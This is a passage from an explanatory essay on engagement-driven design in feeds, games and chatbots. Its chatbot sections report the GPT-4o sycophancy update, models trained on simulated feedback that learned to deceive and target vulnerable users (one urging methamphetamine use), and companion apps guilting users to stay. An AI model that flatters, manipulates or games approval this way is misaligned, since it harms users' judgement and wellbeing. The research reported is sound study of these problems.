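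*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that users wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed, and $47 to leave Instagram. The same users would have paid $24 to have everyone taking part at their university, themselves included, leave TikTok together, and $6 for Instagram. Students without an account would have paid more.

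Combining the two answers gives a rough value for each situation, taking a campus without the platform as zero.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| No students use it | $0 | $0 |
| All students use it, including this one | −$24 | −$6 |
| All the others use it, but this one doesn't | −$79 | −$53 |

The average student is worse off in the second situation than in the first. But a student can only choose between the second and the third, so she keeps using the platform. This can happen even if she can control her impulses and correctly predicts what she will enjoy. When the researchers asked users who wanted a platform gone why they still used it, the most common answer was fear of missing out, which 76% gave for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. The researchers found no such trap with a maps app, which has no social side.

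TikTok users answered differently when asked about money than when asked about preferences. About 60% put a negative value on having TikTok on campus for the next four weeks, but only 33% said they would rather live in a world without it. Some may have wanted a month's break from TikTok rather than its end. The choice was also partly hypothetical, since Bursztyn and colleagues say in a 2023 draft that they would carry out the mass deactivation only if they recruited two thirds of the students at a university. Students put the chance of this for Instagram at about 45%. College students may also care more than most people about what everyone around them is doing.

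If the trap is real, experiments in which individuals quit will understate the effect of everybody quitting, because each quitter is still left out. Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 allows one test. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found that students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations when the site reached their college. That effect is roughly 40% larger than the later experiment found for an individual leaving Facebook. As Allcott and colleagues point out, the site had no news feed at the time, so a ranking algorithm can't explain the decline, though students comparing themselves with their classmates might.

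### What ranking by engagement adds

To isolate the algorithm's effect, researchers have to compare different feeds on the same platform. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

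People rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly higher overall than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political choices lower, by 0.18. Reading the algorithm's tweets made them angrier (by 0.27) but also a little happier (by 0.12). Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm's timeline kept people on the site longer than the chronological one, so for political tweets at least, the algorithm kept people there with tweets they said they didn't want. Across all tweets, the benefit to users was small for so much prediction, but that isn't evidence of harm.

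Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets by what people said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry. It was also less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, and it still had about as much hostility towards them. People may endorse a feed that flatters their side, so stated preferences have faults too. The sample was young and leaned towards the Democrats. The study also captured a single moment, so it can't show how a feed changes people over months.

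In a field experiment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved onto the algorithmic feed used X more, and their opinions on some political issues became more conservative. People who moved off it did not change back to a similar degree. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. In an earlier experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues took people off the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram for three months in 2020. The participants spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change, possibly for the same reason.

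The X result is the closest real-world parallel so far to the simulated recommenders that altered their users. But nobody has shown that the algorithm changed people's opinions because doing so raised later engagement, and the change may have been a side effect.

### Games that people seem to enjoy

Video games attract the same suspicion as feeds, but the evidence on them is more favourable. Players are bad at estimating how long they play, so researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute persuaded publishers to share logs of playing time. In 2021 Niklas Johannes, Matti Vuorre and Andrew Przybylski matched such logs to surveys of 3,274 adults who played *Animal Crossing: New Horizons* or a *Plants vs. Zombies* shooting game. Those who played more reported slightly higher well-being.

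That correlation could arise because cheerful people have more time for games. A year later Vuorre and colleagues followed 38,935 players of seven games over six weeks and found that playing more had little or no effect on later well-being. They estimated that an average player would have to play about ten hours a day more than usual to notice a difference. Why people played mattered more than how long they played. People who played because they wanted to felt better than people who felt they had to, and the second group sounds much like people with more wanting than liking.

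The most direct evidence on enjoyment comes from *PowerWash Simulator*, a game about pressure-washing dirty vehicles and buildings. Its makers released a version that asked players from time to time how they felt. Vuorre and colleagues analysed 67,328 sessions by 8,695 people. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average player's mood was 0.034 higher during play than at the start, and they estimated that about 72% of similar players get some lift. Most of the lift came in the first 15 minutes. The study had no comparison group, so reading a book for the same time might have improved mood as much. It also doesn't show whether a third hour of play was worthwhile, since most of the lift came early.

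During the pandemic, shops in Japan ran lotteries for scarce consoles, which created something closer to an experiment. Using the lotteries and a survey of 97,602 people, Hiroyuki Egami and colleagues estimated that owning a console reduced distress and raised life satisfaction by 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations, depending on the console and the measure. Even the low end of that range is larger than the benefit of leaving Facebook for several weeks. But the winners had wanted a console enough to enter a lottery, and there was less than usual to do outside the home at the time.

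These studies provide little evidence about enjoyment without further value. A player can be in an excellent mood all evening even though she had meant to spend it with her children. The two studies that followed well-being over weeks would detect some of the harm, but only if it made her feel worse within that time. The samples also consist of people who answered a publisher's invitation, and people whose lives had been seriously damaged by a game may be less likely to do so.

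Large surveys of teenagers have given similar results to the studies of adults. In 2019 Amy Orben and Przybylski analysed data on 355,358 adolescents in Britain and the United States, and found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, a correlation of about −0.06. Sceptics about the harms of screens often cite this result. However, when Allcott and colleagues applied ordinary correlational methods to their own data, the estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. This casts doubt on the alarming correlations and also on the reassuring ones, including the first Oxford result.

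### Whether heavy use is an addiction

Economists call a habit an addiction if using something now increases later use and people fail to stick to their plans to use less. By that definition, the experiment with time limits found addiction in many people. Psychiatrists require more evidence, including continued use despite serious harm. The American diagnostic manual recognises gambling disorder but not social media addiction, and it lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs further study. The World Health Organization included gaming disorder in the classification of diseases that took effect in 2022. A diagnosis normally requires a year of impaired control and significant damage to the person's life.

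A group of researchers had objected beforehand that the evidence was weak and that a diagnosis could stigmatise children who simply play a lot. The number of people counted as having a problem depends heavily on the threshold used. In surveys of 18,932 people in four countries, published in 2017, Przybylski and colleagues estimated that between 0.3% and 1% of the population might qualify for a diagnosis of internet gaming disorder. In the time-limit experiment, 41% of participants reported often having at least one sign of more severe phone addiction, such as losing sleep or trying and failing to cut down.

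In a survey of American Instagram users published in 2025, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood found that 18% felt at least somewhat addicted, but only about 2% had enough symptoms to be at risk of addiction. The two psychologists think most heavy users have a strong habit, and they found that describing this habit as an addiction made people feel less in control of it.

This dispute concerns control and harm. A diagnosis doesn't require a loss of pleasure, so someone with gaming disorder may love every hour of play. Somebody who spends 20 listless minutes on a feed every evening has no disorder, even though the feed clearly attracts them without giving them enjoyment.

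### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, after a five-week trial, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman. The plaintiff, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial for undisclosed sums.

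American law largely protects internet companies from liability for what other people post, so the plaintiff's lawyers concentrated on how the companies had built their products. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social* (2026), the features at issue included infinite scroll, which gives a feed no end, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. The companies repeatedly objected that the case was really about content. Meta also said that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". YouTube's lawyers argued that it is a place to share and stream videos, not a social media platform.

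Early in June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in the second week of July, and YouTube followed on 13 July, as AP (2026) reported. Both companies were to set out their arguments later. The verdict doesn't bind other juries, but it could influence thousands of similar lawsuits that were still pending. The day before the verdict, a jury in New Mexico had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a case the state brought over children's mental health and safety. Meta said it would appeal there too.

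In the Los Angeles case, a jury that had heard weeks of evidence held two companies legally responsible for harm to this woman. In California, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm. It must be more than trivial, but it needn't be the only cause. The jury had to think it more likely than not that this test was met. It needed stronger evidence for punitive damages, which require malice, oppression or fraud. If an appeal court overturns the result because the law protects the companies, its ruling won't settle whether the features harmed her.

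The jury did not estimate how many other users the platforms harm, or by how much. A verdict about one plaintiff couldn't establish that, and the experiments couldn't have settled her case. Suppose that leaving Facebook would improve the mood of one user in 25 by 1.5 standard deviations and make no difference to the rest. The average improvement would be 0.06 standard deviations, which is what the 2020 experiment found. The average would be the same if every user improved by 0.06. Many people would have serious claims in the first case, but possibly none would in the second. The experiments can compare groups such as young women and older men, but they can't identify the individual users who would improve by 1.5 standard deviations.

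The trial also did not show what autoplay does on its own. Brennan Schaffner and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 76 Netflix users, and those who turned autoplay off watched less per day and in shorter sessions. Under the model of two systems sharing one user, shorter sessions may be better or worse for the viewer. Allcott and colleagues suggest asking whether people would choose a feature in advance. If someone would rather turn autoplay off before she starts watching, it is probably exploiting poor self-control, but if she would keep it on, it may just be convenient. They say that more research on this distinction would help lawmakers and courts.

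### The European Union's case against addictive design

European regulators can act against a platform without identifying a person it has harmed. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their designs create, including risks to users' physical and mental well-being. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024, and against Facebook and Instagram that May, partly over features that might encourage compulsive use by children.

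In April 2024 the European Commission challenged TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded users with points for watching and liking videos. Such rewards are an unusually clear way to increase use without improving the videos. TikTok suspended the scheme within days and in August promised not to bring it back in the EU.

In the main case, which concerns TikTok's ordinary app, the European Commission announced on 6 February 2026 its preliminary view that the app's design breaks the law. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommendation system, and said that TikTok had not properly assessed how they might harm users, especially children. It also thought that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings false and said it would contest them. A final decision against the company could bring a fine of up to 6% of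 its worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change how it recommends videos. If TikTok first made these changes for a random half of its users, and asked both halves what they had enjoyed and what else they had done that evening, it could measure both gaps at once.

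## Chatbots and AI companions that learn from users' approval

TikTok's software can only choose among videos that people have already made. A chatbot writes a new reply for each user, so training it on users' reactions changes the content itself. Users can also say whether they liked an answer, which can be a better measure of enjoyment than minutes watched, although people can like answers that do them no good.

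### How a chatbot learns from ratings

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This makes it fluent but not very useful, so they train it further on people's judgements. The standard method has three steps.

1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices.
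2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts which one people would pick.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A, with score a, to answer B, with score b, is

1/(1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores mean an even chance. If 60% of people prefer A, then a − b is about 0.41.

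Suppose the woman who practises with two friends shouts at the singer for coming in early, then asks a chatbot whether she was right. Answer A tells her that anyone would have been frustrated and that she did well to speak up. Answer B suggests that the singer was probably nervous and that an apology would help. People who compare the two answers don't find out what happens at the next practice, and 60% of them prefer A.

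Training can turn this mild preference into a strong habit. The best policy multiplies the original odds of giving A rather than B by e^((a − b)/β), where β is the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour. With β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 58, so a chatbot that used to give the two answers equally often would now give A 98% of the time. Real training only approximates this result, but the 40% who preferred B would have little influence on the outcome.

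A chatbot is sycophantic if it pleases users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, examined the kind of ratings that developers use to train chatbots. People were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

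### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

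Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer at 1 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.2 and 0.8. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.92 to 0.62. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.7 to 0.6. The flattering answer wins whenever the main signal has less than 60% of the weight, so several changes that are harmless on their own could together cause the problem.

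The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. The user trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. This evidence was much like the new training signal, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing the signal's faults.

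By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat such problems as a reason to delay one.

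Long-term satisfaction is a better target, but it is still a form of approval. If a chatbot persuades a user that her friends are always at fault, she might be satisfied with it for years. The flattery in April was crude enough for people to notice within days, and a milder version might have lasted much longer. All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, and the company did not publish the weights or data others would need to check its explanation.

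### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes language models that learned by trial and error to win approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. One told a simulated recovering addict to take some methamphetamine to get through his week at work.

Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company would have trouble noticing this in its average approval rate. If manipulation raised approval from 70% to 100% among the vulnerable 2% and changed nothing for the rest, overall approval would rise from 70% to 70.6%, which the company might well welcome.

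Further safety training helped in some of these simulations but backfired in others, where the models manipulated users more subtly. The simulated users were language models instructed how to react. The simulations therefore show what models can learn if some users reward manipulation, but not how often real users do.

### How chatbots judge a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in real products. They put more than 11,000 questions and statements to 11 models and counted how often each model explicitly endorsed something the user had done or planned to do.

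Stanford (2026), the researchers' university, announced that the models endorsed users "49% more often than humans". The difference was probably larger than the factor of one and a half that this implies. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from that rate. The average difference was 48, apparently in percentage points, which would mean the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did.

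Cheng and colleagues tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where readers had decided that they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. This result is less alarming than it looks, because the models had to give one verdict or the other, and random guessing would have sided with the poster about 50% of the time. To distinguish bias from guessing, we would need to know how often the models blamed posters whom readers had cleared.

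The models endorsed 47% of the statements about harmful or dishonest actions, excluding answers without a clear stance. The typical model took a clear stance on about 1,400 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of the total.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

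The effects on judgement were larger when people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel. A friendlier tone did not change the effects. People trusted advice less if they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. If users enjoy the agreement but lose a friend they could have kept, this is an example of the second gap, enjoyment without further value.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to read neutral answers as agreement. So the agreeable chatbot may have made people surer of themselves, or the disapproving one may have made them less sure. They also didn't know who had been right in the real quarrels, and some people may have had nothing to apologise for.

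### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot, with a second model removing any agreeable phrases from its replies. In one experiment, 1,099 people used a chatbot to think through a conflict with another person. Those with the sycophantic version did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those with the neutral version. This suggests that part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the disapproving chatbot, although the two teams measured slightly different things.

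Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. Of these, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These people were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

In the longest of these experiments, 1,364 Americans were randomly assigned to one of the three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic version felt better after their conversations than people with the neutral one. They also felt increasingly understood by it, even though it remembered nothing from one conversation to the next.

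However, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral version (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), even though they spent just as much time with others. They seem to have compared other people less favourably with the chatbot. People with the neutral chatbot felt clearly better understood by other people than by the AI, but with the sycophantic one the difference almost disappeared. Talking to a friend who needs twenty minutes to see your point may be less satisfying after using a chatbot that seemed to understand it at once.

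The effect on social satisfaction was small, and the measure was exploratory rather than a main outcome. The researchers also chose topics on which agreement could do harm. They found no difference in participants' general emotional well-being between the sycophantic chatbot and the other two.

These experiments may not describe the chatbots that people use now. The tests of 11 models in the *Science* paper ran between March and August 2025, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), and included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026, but with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. When the *Science* paper came out, OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. Nobody seems to have published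 the same test on the newest models, so it is hard to tell how far this work has succeeded.

### Replies that delay a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI let users talk to a character, often as a friend or romantic partner. As with a feed, a company can increase use of such an app by making it harder to leave. Julian De Freitas and colleagues looked for signs of this in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They had a language model chat with the characters on six apps and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app.

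About four in ten of these replies used a tactic to keep the user from leaving. Some characters ignored the goodbye, some pressed the user with questions, and some implied that they would be hurt if the user left. One app, Flourish, used none of these tactics, so a companion app can work without them. The study doesn't show why the other apps used them. The companies may have trained their models on engagement, or the models may have copied clingy characters from fiction.

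In later experiments with 3,300 American adults, the tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, which makes this a clear, if brief, case of attraction without enjoyment. Some wanted to stop using the app, so a company using these tactics could lose customers.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

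Over the four weeks, people on average became less lonely and socialised less, both very slightly. Every participant had a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, after the researchers allowed for how lonely they had been at the start. But people chose how long to talk, so this doesn't show that longer conversations caused the loneliness. Somebody whose partner had just moved out, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason.

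People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, compared with 4.4 with text. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people using text, though these advantages disappeared with heavy use. The adjustment makes the result hard to interpret, because the voice itself affected how long people talked. The result still counts against the assumption that a more engaging chatbot must be worse for its users. However, participants averaged only about five minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion all evening.

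### Whether wanting and enjoyment moved apart

Kirk and colleagues designed their trials around the difference between wanting and liking. They found a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, that made the model seek a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted measured amounts of this pattern to create five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, confided in users and claimed to have feelings.

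In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people grew tired of the relationship-seeking versions and came to like the others more.

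Meanwhile, people's sadness when their conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. So enjoyment and attachment diverged as the first gap predicts, although both changes were small.

But sadness at parting isn't quite the same as an urge to return. The sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Somebody may be sad on the last night of an evening class without having wanted to go more often. Participants also had a session every weekday, so the trial didn't measure how often they would have returned by choice. Other measures were mixed. People who had used a relationship-seeking version were about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. When the trial ended, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their chatbot, but on average those with warm versions were no more likely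 to do so than those with cold ones.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their own ratings had changed over the month.

| | Liked the chatbot more | Liked the chatbot less |
|---|---|---|
| Sadder at parting | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Not sadder at parting | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The 23% who liked the chatbot less but missed it more fit the first gap, and Kirk and colleagues see signs of dependency in them. This percentage is weak evidence by itself, because 68.2% of people became sadder and 41.1% liked the chatbot less, so we would expect about 28% to do both if the two changes were unrelated. Liking and sadness usually rose or fell together.

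Comparing the versions gives better evidence, because the researchers assigned them at random. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person ended up in that group. When the conversations were also about personal matters, it was one more in every 11. This is the most direct evidence so far that a chatbot's design can cause the first gap in ordinary users, though the gap affects a minority and the evidence relies on self-reported feelings.

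Moderately warm versions were the most engaging and created the most attachment, while the warmest put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from neutral to the most engaging level. They also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. A developer who trains on ratings of single conversations has a reason to keep increasing relationship-seeking, because those ratings capture the early appeal but not the later decline.

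### A year with Character.AI

Four weeks may be too short to see how a companion affects someone's social life. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again an average of a year later. About a quarter of the 439 had stopped using it. People who had used it intensively at the start were more likely to continue, and later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves.

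A year later, those who were most involved with their chatbots had slightly lower well-being, which was mainly linked to spending less time with other people in person. This link was very weak. Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced time with others. Zhang and colleagues measured current chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same survey, so they cannot establish which came first. Some people may have turned to the chatbot because they already felt low and saw few friends.

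In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week randomised trial, the sycophantic chatbot did not reduce the time people spent with others compared with the neutral one. Chatbots may take longer than three weeks to displace friends, or people with few friends may simply use chatbots more.

### When comfort is a benefit

There is also evidence that companions help. De Freitas, who studied the goodbyes, had earlier led experiments in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In one experiment, the companion reduced loneliness each day for a week. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit, and people underestimated how much the conversations would help.

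In 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues published a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% of whom said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and people whom an app has helped may be more willing to answer questions about it. But a product that did this for even a few of its users would be very valuable.

Kirk and colleagues found a similar lift in mood just after conversations with the warmer versions, though it faded over the month. Warm versions did no more than cold ones for people's loneliness, depression or general well-being. These results are compatible because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without reducing it in the long term, and that temporary relief may still be worth having.

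Whether a user loses anything by taking this comfort depends on what it replaces. Suppose a widower who can't leave his flat talks to an AI companion for an hour before bed. His daughter rings on Sundays, and on other nights he has nobody else to talk to. A hedonist would count the hour as a benefit, and a desire theorist would agree if he wants to talk and knows what he is talking to. An objective-list theorist would say that he has pleasure but not friendship, which is still better than having neither. Yudkowsky objected that people would retreat from one another to artificial partners, but this applies less to a man who already has so little human contact.

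One reply is that loneliness, like hunger, is useful because it makes people look for what they need. If the companion eases his loneliness, the widower may never ring the neighbour who would have come round for cards. Another is that he may become confused about what he is talking to. After a month with a relationship-seeking version, participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial were about 5 points more inclined on a 100-point scale to believe that AI systems are conscious.

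Neither reply shows that he should give the companion up, but they give him reasons to prefer one that asks about the neighbour and lets him go to bed when he says goodnight. If the company rewards longer conversations in training, the companion may learn to say that it will be lonely without him. He might then stay up for another hour out of guilt, and the company would count the longer conversation as a success.

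## What an AI could be told to aim for instead

A company that stopped rewarding longer conversations would have to reward something else, most obviously the user's enjoyment. That might be an improvement for a chatbot with limited powers. Yudkowsky thought it would be a terrible goal for a system powerful enough to reshape the world, because people value many things and losing some of them would be disastrous.

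### Whether one omission can ruin everything

*Complexity of value*, a reference article, sets out the view that any simple goal proposed as all an AI needs is almost certainly wrong. A further claim, fragility, is that a goal with a single part missing may produce a future worth almost nothing. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky writes that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would remove most of the future's expected value. An AI told to maximise enjoyment would have to keep somebody conscious, since enjoyment requires it, but would have no reason to preserve sympathy or boredom.

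Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that even a very intelligent system would see nothing wrong with endless repetition if its designers had left out the values that would make it seem wrong. He also denies wanting the future to look familiar. He would count a galaxy full of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't understand as a success, but he expects such a future only if something that values strangeness and variety works to produce it.

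The researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that his examples remove one part of human value entirely, which tells us little about smaller errors. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. Forgetting boredom is the kind of mistake a person makes when writing down human values from memory. A system that learned them from a lot of data would be more likely to care slightly too much about satisfaction and slightly too little about joy, and she doubts that this would be catastrophic.

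A small model shows where each of them is right. Suppose an AI has 100 hours to divide among four goods, and an equal split is best. If the goods can partly replace one another, their total value is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each. If every good is indispensable, the total value is the fourth root of the product of those hours. The table shows how much of the best possible value the AI achieves when it maximises a mistaken version of the formula.

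| The AI's mistake | Goods can replace one another | Every good is indispensable |
|---|---|---|
| One good has 20% too little weight | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| One good is missing | 87% | 0% |
| Three goods are missing | 50% | 0% |

Grace is right about small errors in both columns, and Yudkowsky is right about omissions if the goods are indispensable. "Maximise enjoyment" belongs in the bottom row, so Grace's argument does little to support it.

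The model assumes that the AI can't fake any of the goods, which is generous. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument that small errors matter too. The argument is a strong form of Goodhart's law. A slightly wrong goal may agree with the right one in ordinary cases, but the option that scores highest on the wrong goal in a much wider search may be no better than one picked at random. Carlsmith adds that the argument isn't conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the two goals stop agreeing.

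An image generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimiser would look for whatever scores highest as a face, and high-scoring images can look nothing like the object they are meant to show. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for high-scoring images of familiar objects. They found pictures that looked to people like static or abstract patterns, but a classifier labelled them as those objects with over 99% confidence. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue more generally that Grace's objections either have answers already or no longer apply if the case for danger changes slightly.

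Carlsmith also points out that some of his friends would be content with repeated bliss or life in an experience machine. If every difference in values is fatal under strong optimisation, he argues, those friends are as dangerous to Yudkowsky's future as a misguided AI would be, and so perhaps is everyone else. But he thinks plenty of people would do far better than a misguided AI, which suggests near misses can be tolerable. So it is worth looking for a better target than enjoyment even if nobody can find a perfect one.

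### Four ways to score two evenings

Suppose a company wants to compare the woman's evening on the feed with her evening learning a song. During each evening, it asks her every ten minutes whether she is enjoying herself. A week later, it asks how glad she is to have spent each evening that way. It also has a note, made each afternoon, of how she planned to spend the evening. Finally, she spends two weeks away from both activities, and the company counts the days she goes back to each in her first week home.

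| Target | Feed | Song | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at the time | 60% of answers positive | 40% of answers positive | Feed |
| Endorsement a week later | 3 out of 10 | 9 out of 10 | Song |
| Time that matched her plan | 10 of 120 minutes (8%) | 150 of 180 minutes (83%) | Song |
| Return after a break | 5 days | 1 day | Feed |

The numbers are invented but consistent with one another. She can laugh at the clips, regret them, and still open the app most days because it takes a second, while the song requires three people to find a free evening.

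**Satisfaction ratings** are the easiest of these to collect. In 2021 YouTube explained that it asks some viewers to rate videos, counts watch time as valued only when the video gets four or five stars, and trains a model to predict how other viewers would have answered. Viewers decide what is good, but the company chooses the question and when to ask it. A system can also get high ratings by pleasing people in ways that harm them, as sycophantic chatbots do. In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, looking for replies that could distort users' beliefs or values, or lead users to act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these effects.

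**Later endorsement** lets people judge an experience after seeing its consequences. It would identify clips they had forgotten by morning. But people judge from memory, and memory is selective. In an experiment published in 1993, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 men hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. Another trial added 30 seconds, during which the water warmed by a degree. Asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. A feed that optimised for next-day approval could exploit this by saving its best clip for last. It could also become better at supplying excuses. Asking people later is slow, so a company would probably train a model to predict their answers, and the system might then exploit the model's errors.

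**Goals stated in advance** let people decide earlier, when they are calmer. Shirali treats a user's intention as specific to each session. A student may want a long conversation with a chatbot, while an engineer wants a quick answer. Someone using a therapy chatbot may want to make progress, though the chatbot could prolong the conversation by offering only affirmation. A system that knows the intention can serve it, but the wording matters. If the woman had written "relax" on Tuesday afternoon instead of "ten minutes of clips", the feed might have scored 100%. A system could steer her towards vague goals that are easy to meet, perhaps by suggesting them in a menu. People also write down goals because they think they ought to have them, and may be glad when an evening doesn't go as planned.

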